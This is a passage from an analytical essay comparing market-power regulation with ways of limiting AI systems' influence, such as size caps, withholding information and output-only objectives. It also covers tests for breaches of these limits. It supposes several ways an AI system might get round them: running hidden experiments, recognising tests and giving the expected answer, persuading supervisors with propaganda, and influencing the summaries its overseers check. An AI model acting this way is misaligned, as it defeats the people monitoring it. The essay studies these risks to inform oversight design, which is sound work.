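Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that such failures are typical when information is imperfect or people cannot insure against every risk. Even a government that faced the same limits could usually improve on what price takers do. In 2018, Eduardo Dávila and Anton Korinek distinguished two mechanisms. A price change can move money between people who need it to different degrees, as in this example, which can lead to too much or too little borrowing. A falling price can also reduce the value of loan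 collateral, which forces further sales and generally leads to too much borrowing.

Each of the hundred funds is right that its own influence on the price is tiny. If one owner bought them all, it would count the full 67 cents and borrow less. A rule that made the owner ignore its effect on the price would bring back the excessive borrowing. Without the rule, the owner would borrow too little, because it would count as a loss the 33 cents that the buyers gain. In this case it would be better to leave the funds as price takers and tax each borrowed dollar about 8 cents.

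Small changes in debt can also have sudden effects. When all the funds sell together, each can raise at most 25 dollars, by selling half its units at 50 dollars. If each had borrowed 26 dollars, none could repay, although a fund that looked only at the price before the sale would have thought its debt was safe.

### Keeping AI systems small

Unlike Lange's rule, a limit on size does not depend on the manager's obedience. A regulator could cap the share of a market that one AI system serves, as some prediction markets capped each trader's stake. The system could then pursue its goal without restraint, because it would have little influence to exploit.

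Such a cap gives up the benefits of scale. A navigation service that reaches one driver in ten has less information about traffic than one that reaches them all, and ten services duplicate much of each other's work. The cap must also apply to all copies of a model combined, because copies that change their output together have the influence of one large seller.

If a system outgrew its cap, its operator could detect the change by varying the system's output at random and measuring how far the outcome moved, as the search researchers did when they rearranged results. An effect larger than expected from the system's share would be a warning, and so would copies whose outputs moved together.

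A cap works poorly when influence does not depend on market share. The commuting app with a thousandth of the drivers still had full influence over its own users, and the persuasive chatbot changed people's choices in individual conversations.

### Withholding what reveals influence

Designers could instead let a system grow but withhold the information it would need to learn what effect it has. The sole seller who knew only the average price stayed at 50 units indefinitely. Designers could similarly remove records of the system's past outputs from its training data, or prevent it from running experiments.

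The system would then be worse at tasks where its influence matters. A navigation service that had no data on how many drivers followed its advice might send them all down the same side street, detect the jam, and send them all back. Only its designer could damp these swings. Hayek's manager faced a similar problem when he had to ignore a price rise he knew was coming.

The first sign of a breach might be experimentation. If a system that should answer similar questions in the same way starts to vary its answers for no evident reason, it might be testing how the world responds. A system can also learn the missing information indirectly, for instance from news reports about itself.

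Hiding the wrong fact can make a system exploit its influence more. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an alignment post, describes two selfish agents who would normally betray each other in the prisoner's dilemma. If there is an even chance that the game will swap their actions, each agent's expected payoff is the average of both agents' payoffs, so both do best to cooperate.

The same thing can happen on the hundred farms. If each farm's program accounts for how output affects the price and maximizes its own profit, it grows just under half a unit. Suppose instead that each program assigns equal probability to receiving the profit of any of the hundred farms. It then maximizes the average profit, so it grows a third of a unit. Together the programs produce the monopoly output without communicating or reasoning about copies.

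### Objectives over output alone

Hubinger proposed restricting what a system cares about rather than its size or knowledge. He distinguished goals about the state of the world, goals about the system's own experience, and goals about its output. A forecaster that wants its forecasts to come true has a goal about the world, and may try to change the world to match them. One that wants to experience high scores might gather resources to simulate itself receiving them. Hubinger wanted a forecaster that tries only to give the best prediction, without considering what will happen afterward.

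Lerner's rule has the same structure. If the price is 50 dollars, the manager maximizes 50q − q²/2, where 50 is a constant. The calculation doesn't include the effect of output on the price.

Demski worried that designers could rewrite any goal about the world as a goal about output by scoring each output according to its expected consequences. The monopolist's profit, for example, is 100q − 3q²/2, which depends on output alone. Hubinger agreed, and specified that the calculation of the score must not use the output's consequences. Two systems can therefore have goals that look alike when written down, even though only one is restricted in Hubinger's sense.

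Another participant in the discussion added that "output" must mean the answer as the program defines it. If it means the physical state of some memory cells, the goal is again about the world, and the system might try to protect or alter the hardware.

The proposal leaves self-fulfilling forecasts unresolved. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it will survive can keep depositors calm, so either would turn out to be correct. A system that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer one, yet the choice matters a great deal to the depositors. Hubinger was not very concerned about this as long as the system was not choosing between such forecasts in order to deceive anyone.

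The main drawback is that a system with such a goal cannot take responsibility for results, so someone else has to judge whether its advice will work. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a system that seeks a supervisor's approval for a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. The supervisor cannot judge the novel's effects without reading it, and may be persuaded by it while reading. If the supervisor rejects anything unclear, the system can do only things with obvious and immediate benefits, and will be less useful than unrestricted competitors.

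A tester can look for a breach of the rule by changing only the system's influence on the price. Suppose the tester always tells a seller that the price is 50 dollars when the seller makes 50 units, but varies how much it says each extra unit lowers the price. A price taker makes 50 units every time. A seller that accounts for its effect on the price makes 33.3 units if each unit lowers the price by one dollar, and 30 if each lowers it by two.

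*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a similar test for systems that should ignore the future. Pressing a button gives the system one point in the current round of training and takes away ten in the next. A system that cares only about the current round should press it. But it might refrain if it reasons that earlier versions of itself think the same way and so made the same choice. If every version refrains, each scores nine points more than if every version had pressed. Training that rewards only the current round may therefore not produce a system that reasons only about that round.

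A system that recognizes either test can still give the expected answer, so a tester would also want to check whether the system's internal calculations use information about its own influence.

### Where the comparison weakens

Electricity regulators have advantages that AI regulators would lack. The price is one public number, and PJM can compare it with the cost of fuel. When a supplier has too much influence, PJM can replace its bid with a reasonable estimate of what a price taker would have bid. Nobody can similarly calculate what a chatbot would have said if it had ignored its effect on the reader.

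People's beliefs are also harder to observe than a price. They differ from person to person, and a researcher has to estimate what each person would have believed without the agent's influence. The public deliberations that Hewitt and colleagues used are one possible benchmark, but they exist for only a few issues, and a change of opinion can be harmless even if it does not match the outcome of a deliberation.

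An AI system may write the summaries its supervisors rely on, so the influence it is supposed to ignore can include its influence on the people who check whether it complies. A wheat market doesn't raise this problem, because a farmer's crop has no effect on the judgment of the inspector who measures it. Lange's managers come closest to the AI system's position, since they supplied the cost figures that the board used to judge them.

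A rule can also work in one market and leave the same companies with influence in another. PJM runs a separate capacity market, where it holds auctions to pay plant owners to be available in a future year. Monitoring Analytics found the three most recent auctions uncompetitive, although the energy market was competitive, and described market power in the capacity market as endemic. It attributes recent high capacity prices mainly to demand from data centers, so market power is only part of the explanation. Still, the monitor knows which markets a power company sells in and can examine each one. A general-purpose AI system might advise a company on prices, write its software and answer its customers' questions, and a rule about prices would cover only the first task.
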